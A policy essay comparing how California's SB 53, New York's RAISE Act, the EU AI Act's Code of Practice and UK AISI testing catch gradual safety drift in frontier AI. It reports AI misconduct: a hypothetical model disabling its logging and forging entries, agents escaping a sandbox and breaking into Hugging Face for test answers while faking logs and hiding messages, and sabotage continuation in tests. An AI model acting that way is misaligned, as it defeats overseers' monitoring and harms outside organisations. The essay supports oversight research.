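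A catastrophic risk under SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
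- evades the control of its developer or user.

Ten separate attacks that each killed ten people would therefore not count. The definition also excludes information that is already available in much the same form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". This wording guards against one kind of drift, because a developer cannot excuse its model's dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's model gives them too.

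### Duties that bear on drift

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. They include its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents and what leads it to update the framework. The law sets no capability thresholds of its own, so a company that promises little has little to violate. A large developer must also:

- review the framework at least once a year
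- publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days
- publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and any role of outside evaluators when it releases a new frontier model
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

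The 30-day rule makes it harder to loosen a threshold quietly, but it doesn't require advance notice. A developer that raises a threshold on 1 March and releases a model under the new wording on 5 March can wait until 31 March to publish and explain the change. The explanation can cite competition, as it can under the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's own policy sets an earlier deadline, requiring the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

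The summaries of internal risk are better suited to catching habituation, because they do not depend on a release or an accident. An official who read four in a row might notice a trend that the company's staff had stopped seeing. But the company decides what goes into a summary, and the law does not require anyone in government to compare it with the previous one.

SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This should help when more efficient training methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The annual review covers who must report, but it leaves out the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which determine what they must report.

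### Critical safety incidents

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

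Late amendments limited two categories of reportable incidents, those involving model weights and loss of control, to cases that cause death or bodily injury, according to the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A developer whose most dangerous model is stolen therefore has no duty under this law to report the theft until someone is hurt.

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* also accepts incident reports from the public. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

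Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Starting in January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. Only the Attorney General can sue for a fine, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. For the smallest companies that can be fined, this maximum is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

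### One incident under each category

In a hypothetical case, a developer uses a model to maintain its own software. One night the model switches off a process that records its actions, then adds false entries so the record looks complete. An engineer discovers this three weeks later, and nobody has been hurt.

The table compares this incident with the same behaviour in a test designed to provoke it.

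| Category | During internal use | In a test designed to provoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Not reportable, because nobody took or changed the weights and nobody was hurt | Not reportable |
| Catastrophe | Not reportable, because there was no large-scale harm | Not reportable |
| Loss of control | Not reportable, because nobody was hurt | Not reportable |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Not reportable, however great the risk |

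If a model deceives its developer and subverts its monitoring during internal use, the developer must still decide whether the incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", as the fourth category requires. The company could reasonably decide that it doesn't if the model was tidying old code and could do little else. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the model was also highly capable of hacking and had access to critical systems. The law gives no examples and doesn't specify how large an increase is material.

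If the company decides that the incident qualifies, it has 15 days from discovery to report it, so the three weeks of concealment do not count toward the deadline. If it decides that the incident does not qualify, the state receives no incident report to review. The incident might still appear in the next summary of internal risk, and the company would violate the law if it ignored a procedure for such incidents in its own framework.

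Excluding tests makes sense because developers run them to find bad behaviour, and having to report every instance they found might discourage them from making the tests hard. But suppose a model deceives its developer in 2 per cent of such tests, and its successors do so in 8 per cent and then 20 per cent. That trend would be a serious warning, but it would not lead to any incident reports.

### Why small anomalies go unreported

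Most of the SB 53 categories require injury or large-scale damage, so these incidents become reportable only after the harm has occurred. A similar rule for the space shuttle would not have required NASA to report O-ring damage before Challenger broke apart, because every earlier crew had returned safely.

The fourth category is meant to catch dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt, but the law does not specify the baseline for judging whether risk has "materially increased". If the baseline is the original expectation that a model will never tamper with its monitoring, even a first attempt is a large increase in risk. But if the baseline is last month, when the model made four similar attempts, a fifth adds very little. A developer that has got used to the behaviour could therefore honestly conclude that the latest case is not reportable.

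Some companies already measure anomalies too small for an incident report. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that models' awareness of being tested limits what such results can show. Still, a series of these rates could show behaviour improving or worsening even when no single serious event occurs, but SB 53 does not require developers to report the rates.

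Requiring a separate report for every flag would create another problem, because officials who received thousands might soon stop reading them closely. Periodic counts, with a few cases described in detail, would be easier to use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make. The report broadly favours SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but finds that the state needs to ensure it learns enough about serious incidents.

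If the first yearly summary lists no incidents, readers will not know whether the models behaved well, the companies failed to report incidents, or the threshold was too high.

### The Hugging Face breach

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models broke out of their test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software, then moving between machines until they reached one with internet access. They broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions.

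At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The breach does not fit the first three categories, since it caused no known injuries or damage on the scale of $1 billion. The deception category is harder to rule out. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer and OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

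There was also evidence of deception. METR and Redwood Research reported in late August, after Snow had spoken, that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The remaining question is whether this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The state can reasonably argue that an attempt to steal test answers did not. But the fact that the models broke into another company without instructions gives some reason to think that they could cause a larger disaster.

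If an unauthorised attack involving hundreds of agents does not have to be reported, companies have reason to conclude that smaller incidents don't either. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, or a May incident in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website.

The public learned the details of the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI chose to disclose them and let outside investigators in. OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. A mandatory report would have given officials an account whether or not OpenAI chose to provide one, though the public would not necessarily have learned more, since the state would have kept the report confidential.

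State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Newsom's office replies that SB 53 was designed to change as threats develop. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had previously opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

The state's reporting page does not show how many incident reports the state has received. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

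### Alleged violations by OpenAI

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in several releases. Its February complaint alleged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked misalignment safeguards required by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework but conceded to Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the model's safety report that the safeguards were required only for models with long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

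OpenAI published its interpretation of the rule alongside the first model to benefit from it. Even if the company had always meant the rule that way, this was a poor way to settle an ambiguity, because a developer trying to prevent drift would have clarified the rule before it knew the results.

The second complaint came in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year. After publishing its Frontier Governance Framework in May, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing the risk tiers the framework calls for. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53.

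For cyberattacks, the missing tiers matter little because the top two tiers closely match the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. Readers can therefore tell that a Critical rating for Astra corresponds to Tier 3. The complaint is stronger for loss of control, because the framework has no equivalent rating for most of that risk.

OpenAI left itself some discretion in the document by promising to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calling most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory. It could also argue that the alignment tests in Astra's system card were the required assessment. But the framework lists loss of control among the risks whose severity and probability OpenAI currently estimates, and SB 53 requires a summary of such assessments with each new frontier model. OpenAI should therefore have summarised its estimate or, if it made none, seems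 to have departed from its framework.

Nobody has yet proved either complaint in court.

#### Two documents, one of them binding

OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that SB 53 requires, so the Preparedness Framework remains voluntary. This arrangement is defensible because the threat of fines gives companies a reason to keep binding promises vague.

However, some of OpenAI's firmest promises are only in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework omits the rule on misalignment safeguards for High cyber models, which was at issue in February. It commits OpenAI only to "appropriate" measures, so a watchdog would now find it harder to make the same complaint. It also omits the duty to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified its safeguards.

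OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It could argue that SB 53's 30-day rule on publishing and justifying changes applies only to the separate document the law requires. The law's ban on misleading statements would still cover what the company says about managing catastrophic risk under either document, but it would not stop OpenAI from openly weakening a voluntary promise.

OpenAI also makes the first decision about whether an event is reportable. Staff sort and investigate possible incidents under an internal plan, then analyse whether the law requires a report. The plan covers more kinds of incident than the law does, so a periodic count of incidents handled under it could provide much of the missing information about small anomalies.

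### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was already building an AI oversight programme in February 2026 (The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). After the Hugging Face breach, he opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI (Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). Iowa led a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI on 3 August, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later.

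Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices and alleged that it had misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state wants a court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, so such an order would probably have to rest on another law.

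The case shows that an incident can fall below the reporting threshold and still lead to serious legal action. A subpoena can also cover the questions about OpenAI's response that the outside investigators agreed not to examine. But this kind of scrutiny began only after a conspicuous breach, so it is weak protection when the warnings are small and nobody outside the company has heard about them.

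### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in its amended form on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes a law much like California's. The two laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the same figures for catastrophic risk, 50 people or $1 billion. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. These reports are also exempt from public records law.

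The main difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report, while California gives them 15 days. A shorter deadline helps officials respond to an emergency and gives a company less time to persuade itself not to report. But it does little to prevent habituation, because stolen weights and loss of control still need to be reported only if someone is injured.

New York has stronger provisions for repeated violations and for staffing. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The higher fine helps counter drift by making later violations more expensive, when a company might otherwise come to see them as routine.

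Large developers must also register with New York's AI oversight office, which opened its portal on 10 November. The office had announced its first full-time hire only in September, when the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a kill switch (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's Attorney General created a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

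Illinois has adopted a third law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Three states collect reports, so each could end up with only part of the record. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then compare what a company had told each state, and might notice a pattern of incidents sooner.

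## The EU AI Act and its code for the most capable models

In the European Union, companies that provide the most capable AI models report incidents to one body, the European Commission's AI Office, which also enforces the rules on these models. In the United States, three states will each hold part of the record on AI incidents.

The rules come from Article 55 of the EU AI Act. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers that arise from the most advanced abilities. Their providers must:

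- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties are very general. In July 2025 a group of independent experts spelled them out in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is voluntary, and a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Because Article 55 is binding, a company that doesn't sign has to show this some other way.

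The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model could drop out of the category when rivals overtake it, as under the Seoul commitments. The fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP makes this less likely. But the experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu they warned that the threshold might not remain suitable for much longer. If the Commission raised it only to keep the group small, models as dangerous as today's would fall outside the rules.

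### Tiers that no model has reached yet

Each signatory must write a safety framework containing "systemic risk tiers", the Code's name for alarm thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, though a company may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. Every signatory needs tiers for weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For any other risk it identifies, a company may use different criteria if tiers don't suit that risk.

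The Code requires at least one tier for each risk that the model has not reached. Four months before the Code appeared, Anthropic had dropped a similar promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Under the Code, a company whose model reaches its top tier for cyberattacks has to write a higher one. However, the company chooses how much higher, and it could pick a level that no model will reach for years.

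Two other requirements make that harder to hide. The company must estimate in its framework when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. The AI Office can later compare this forecast with what happened, which outsiders could not do with Anthropic's forecasts about automated research. The company must also apply its tiers with a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. The Code does not specify the size of the margin, so a company could shrink it without changing its tiers.

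A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. If it doesn't, or can foresee that it soon won't, it must add safeguards or restrict the model, then assess the risk again. The code makes no exception for a company whose rivals proceed anyway.

Under the Code, a company no longer has to protect a model from theft once anyone offers a more capable model for download. This exemption is usually sensible, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the Code doesn't specify whether a model must be weaker at everything to qualify, so one that was mediocre overall but unusually good at virology might lose its protection because of someone else's release.

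OpenAI's framework for regulators includes manipulation because it is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, although the company's Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion. The regulators' version has mostly exploratory tiers for loss of control, which is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement for measurable tiers for that risk.

### How a company may change its framework

Signatories must keep a changelog that describes how and why they changed each version. They must give the AI Office the complete, unredacted text within five business days of approving a change. SB 53 allows 30 days but requires publication. Under the Code, the public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

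A company can change its framework without outside approval. It must approve its first framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, but the Code does not clearly extend this rule to later versions. A company could therefore raise a tier and release a model under it days before the AI Office sees the new text.

The Code is stricter about when a company must review its framework. It must do so every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate or staff are not following it. Serious incidents, near misses and weakening safeguards can all be reasons. Each review must list and explain every departure from the framework since the previous review. This is similar to Anthropic's duty to report deviations in its Risk Reports, except that under the Code a regulator can ask for the evidence.

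By the time it releases a model, a company must also give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies its view that the risk is acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report. Suppose NASA had written in 1981 that its case for flying would fail if hot gas ever got past a primary O-ring. The January 1985 flight would have met that condition, and managers could not simply have called the result acceptable.

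A company must normally update the report for its most capable models every six months. The report must include all the test results needed to understand the risk, compare scores across versions of the model, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If companies keep their tests comparable, which the Code doesn't require, these reports could give the AI Office a baseline covering several years, which system cards rarely provide.

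### Outside evaluators

Before release, independent external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk unless the company judges the model similarly safe to an earlier one or can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In the second case, the company must treat the missing evaluation as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

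The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can do this work. It also allows a half-hearted search, since the company writes the call and judges the applicants.

The Code's definition of independence is stricter than Anthropic's rule against depending "entirely" on AI developers, because it excludes anyone who depends on the company financially at all. People could still disagree about whether a large contract counts as dependence.

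After release, companies must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days except in unusual circumstances. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review in October. This did not break the rule because METR was reviewing a report, but it would have if METR had been testing a model under the rule.

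### Four models and one reference

The exception for similarly safe models is meant to avoid repeating a full round of outside testing that may find nothing new, such as when a company releases a cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. For each risk, the company compares the new model with the earlier one, called a safe reference model. If the new model qualifies, the company needs no outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the company also doesn't have to provide six-monthly updates or a public summary.

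To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may also disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. Those allowances could add up. In this invented example, a company treats two percentage points on a hacking test as minor, and outsiders have fully tested only model A.

| Model | Tasks solved | Gain on the previous model | Gain on model A |
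|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | – | – |
| B | 42% | 2 points | 2 points |
| C | 44% | 2 points | 4 points |
| D | 46% | 2 points | 6 points |

If the company compares each model with the one before it, all three newer models qualify. Model D solves 15 per cent more tasks than model A, but no outsider has had to test any model since A.

The main obstacle to such a chain is the definition of a reference model, which must have either completed the full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared. Model B skipped the outside evaluation, so on a strict reading it cannot serve as a reference, and the company has to compare C and D with A. Their gains over A are four and six points, which are much harder to call minor.

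A company could argue that B completed the full assessment because the exception is part of it. The strict reading, that it didn't, is better because the Code elsewhere describes similarly safe models as having skipped parts of the assessment. But it would be safer for the Code to say explicitly that a model that used the exception can't become a reference.

The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other change likely to raise the risk. It must allow for measurement error and defend the comparison in its Model Report, where the AI Office can see which reference it used. If a reference turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

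The rule is unlikely to help with flagship models, which usually score well above their predecessors, but it is riskier for the many smaller releases in between. A company can also use a model from before July 2025 as a reference even if nobody assessed that model under the Code.

### Reporting a serious incident

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's definition depends on harm. As DLA Piper (2025) explains, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system. It must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

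- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code adds deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
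| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A company must report an incident once it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, even without proof. The timeline below applies the five-day rule to a hypothetical break-in.

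| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 March | An AI agent breaks into a freight company's network and copies its customer records |
| 10 March | The developer finds from its logs that its model was running the agent, and the five days begin |
| 15 March | Initial report due, covering the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the response |
| 12 April and 10 May | Intermediate reports due, at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved |
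| 20 May | The developer finishes its corrective measures, which resolves the incident |
| 19 July | Final report due within 60 days, including an analysis of the root cause |

If the agent had also irreversibly disrupted a major port, the developer would have had to report by 12 March. California allows 15 days and would probably not require a report of this break-in, because nobody was hurt.

The company must keep its records of the incident for at least five years. It must also collect relevant information before anything goes wrong. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes this duty as going well beyond occasional reporting. Anthropic's classifier gap illustrates the need for it, because the gap left no such record.

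#### Near misses

The Code does not require a separate incident report for a near miss, which it defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If a model switched off its developer's logging but harmed nobody, the developer would have no deadline for reporting it.

But the Code still lists near misses among the reasons to update a Model Report, and the company must send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. When a company reports a serious incident, it should also include any pattern of near misses connected to that incident. SB 53 has no equally direct provisions on near misses.

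A company has to update its report only when it has reason to believe that its case for safety has been "materially undermined". This rule has the same weakness as SB 53's test of "materially increased" risk, because staff who have got used to a behaviour may feel that another instance of it changes nothing.

#### High-risk systems under Article 73

Article 73 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on that duty, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) summarises. On 4 November the Commission published a separate reporting template for providers of systemic-risk models, based on the Code's list of required information (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*).

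### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the other signatories develop smaller models, to which that chapter doesn't apply.

Mistral signed the code but had still not published a safety framework under the Seoul commitments by December 2025. If it provides a model with systemic risk, it now has to give the AI Office a safety framework.

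Meta refused to sign the code, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories. Article 55 still applies to any of them that offers a systemic-risk model in the EU. The AI Office has to judge each company's own way of complying, and may find it harder to compare that company's record with the others'.

### New powers and postponed rules

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not enforce them. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models from before that date into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The powers that began on 2 August 2026 appear in Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*:

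- The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91).
- It can evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92).
- It can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93).
- It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, while fines under SB 53 are capped at $1 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

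Before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds talks with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. A company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, so binding commitments could be a strong protection against drift. The company could not withdraw them just because a rival had released a stronger model.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Draft rules from October would let six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The extra time would help in cases of gradual drift, which may become visible only after several generations of models.

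The AI Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in 2026, did not change these powers or the duties under Article 55. It postponed mainly the rules for high-risk systems. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until those dates.

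### The first requests and reports

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent theft of their models, how much access outside evaluators get and what companies do with the evaluators' recommendations. The last question is useful because neither the Code nor Anthropic's policy requires a company to act on a critical review.

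OpenAI had already reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

OpenAI's record on reporting smaller incidents is less clear. In one incident, its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report about it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* states that OpenAI did not report the use of a German-language website as a makeshift forum, which appears to be the same incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, supports Cornelißen's account but doubts that the law required the report. A Commission spokesman would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether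 OpenAI met any deadline.

OpenAI filed no report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and said it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting the term "serious incident" narrowly.

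If the researchers are right and the attempt failed, it looks like a near miss, and OpenAI might have had to send the AI Office an updated Model Report but not an incident report. The public learned of the attempt four months later from people outside the company. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of misaligned behaviour and announced an internal process for reporting them faster.

In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews). OpenAI's case concerned Hugging Face, and Anthropic's concerned unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports.

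There are grounds to doubt that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. The Act's definition refers to an AI "system" and doesn't list cybersecurity breaches. The Code does list them, but the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. The breach also involved an unreleased model. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, but it can't extend the law. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI did have to report the breach, but that companies might not have to report similar incidents in future.

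The Commission has meanwhile taken a firmer tone. On 11 September its spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control, and mentioned recalls as a last resort. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but now conceivable.

### Too strict or too loose?

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it goes far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act on some points, since Article 55 requires evaluation but doesn't mention independent evaluators, fixed deadlines or near misses. A company may reasonably object when guidance on a law adds duties that legislators never voted on.

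A duty to "assess and mitigate" risk means very little until someone describes what that involves. Without the Code, each company would write its own description and could change it later. Meta was free to refuse the Code, but companies are under practical pressure to follow it because those that do have an easier time with the AI Office.

Critics from the other side object that providers still set their own tiers, which is the more serious problem for drift. METR (2025) offers companies a sample framework that follows the Code's structure, but a company can fill in every section and still choose tiers that are far too high. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) offers a more hopeful view, that the Code will push developers towards measurably safer practices.

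If the code had fixed the same tiers for every company, the drafters would have had to choose numbers in 2025 for tests that may since have become too easy for models, and changing those numbers would have taken another long negotiation. The AI Office receives every signatory's framework without redactions, so it can more simply compare the tiers for one risk and ask the company with the highest tier to explain why.

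## Government institutes that test successive models

The EU's AI Office relies mainly on tests that developers choose and can replace from one model to the next. Some governments have institutes that run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has been testing frontier models since November 2023.

Repeated tests by one body can counter drift by letting people compare a new result with all the earlier ones. If the rate of dangerous answers rises by a few points with each release, a developer's staff may compare each new result only with the last one. An institute has no product to launch, and if it has put the same questions to every generation of model, it can see the whole increase. Its staff do not need to remember the first model, or to have stayed alarmed, because the old result is on file.

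This works only if the old and new results are comparable, and keeping them comparable has turned out to be difficult.

### The British institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It tests models before and after release and passes its findings to developers so they can strengthen their safeguards (UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*).

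Developers grant this access voluntarily. They sometimes let the institute switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so it can measure a model's full ability. In the institute's most recent work on misbehaviour, its researchers could also read the models' complete written reasoning, which ordinary users cannot see.

UK AISI published its first analysis of trends across model generations, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. Two of the report's data series show how much the results depend on what stays the same from one test to the next.

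| Series | Earlier result | Later result | Held constant | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% solved in early 2024 | About 50% solved in 2025 | The level of difficulty | The models and the tools around them |
| Time for experts to find a universal jailbreak | Minutes | Several hours | The goal | The models, their safeguards and possibly the experts' skill |

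The cyber result rose about fivefold in under two years. A developer that releases a model every few months would have seen this as a series of moderate improvements, none of them an obvious reason to stop.

The jailbreak series shows an improvement in safety. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold increase between model generations in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The institute still got past the safeguards of every system it tested, so recording only whether each system could be broken would not have shown this progress.

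A series like this can also help distinguish honest revision from drift. A developer that wants to relax a rule on misuse could point to a measured gain in its safeguards, and others could check it. But the measure is of limited use for such a decision, because once one expert has spent several hours finding a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it in seconds.

### Two rounds of sabotage tests

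The institute has also tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage AI safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. In the first round it tested Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, and found no sabotage (UK AISI).

In the second round, no model began sabotaging research unprompted. UK AISI also ran "continuation" tests, which check whether a model carries on with sabotage that is already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7.

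The institute changed its set of tests after the first round, so the difference between that round's clean result and the later 7 per cent does not establish a deterioration. Only the results on unprompted sabotage can be roughly compared, and they stayed at zero.

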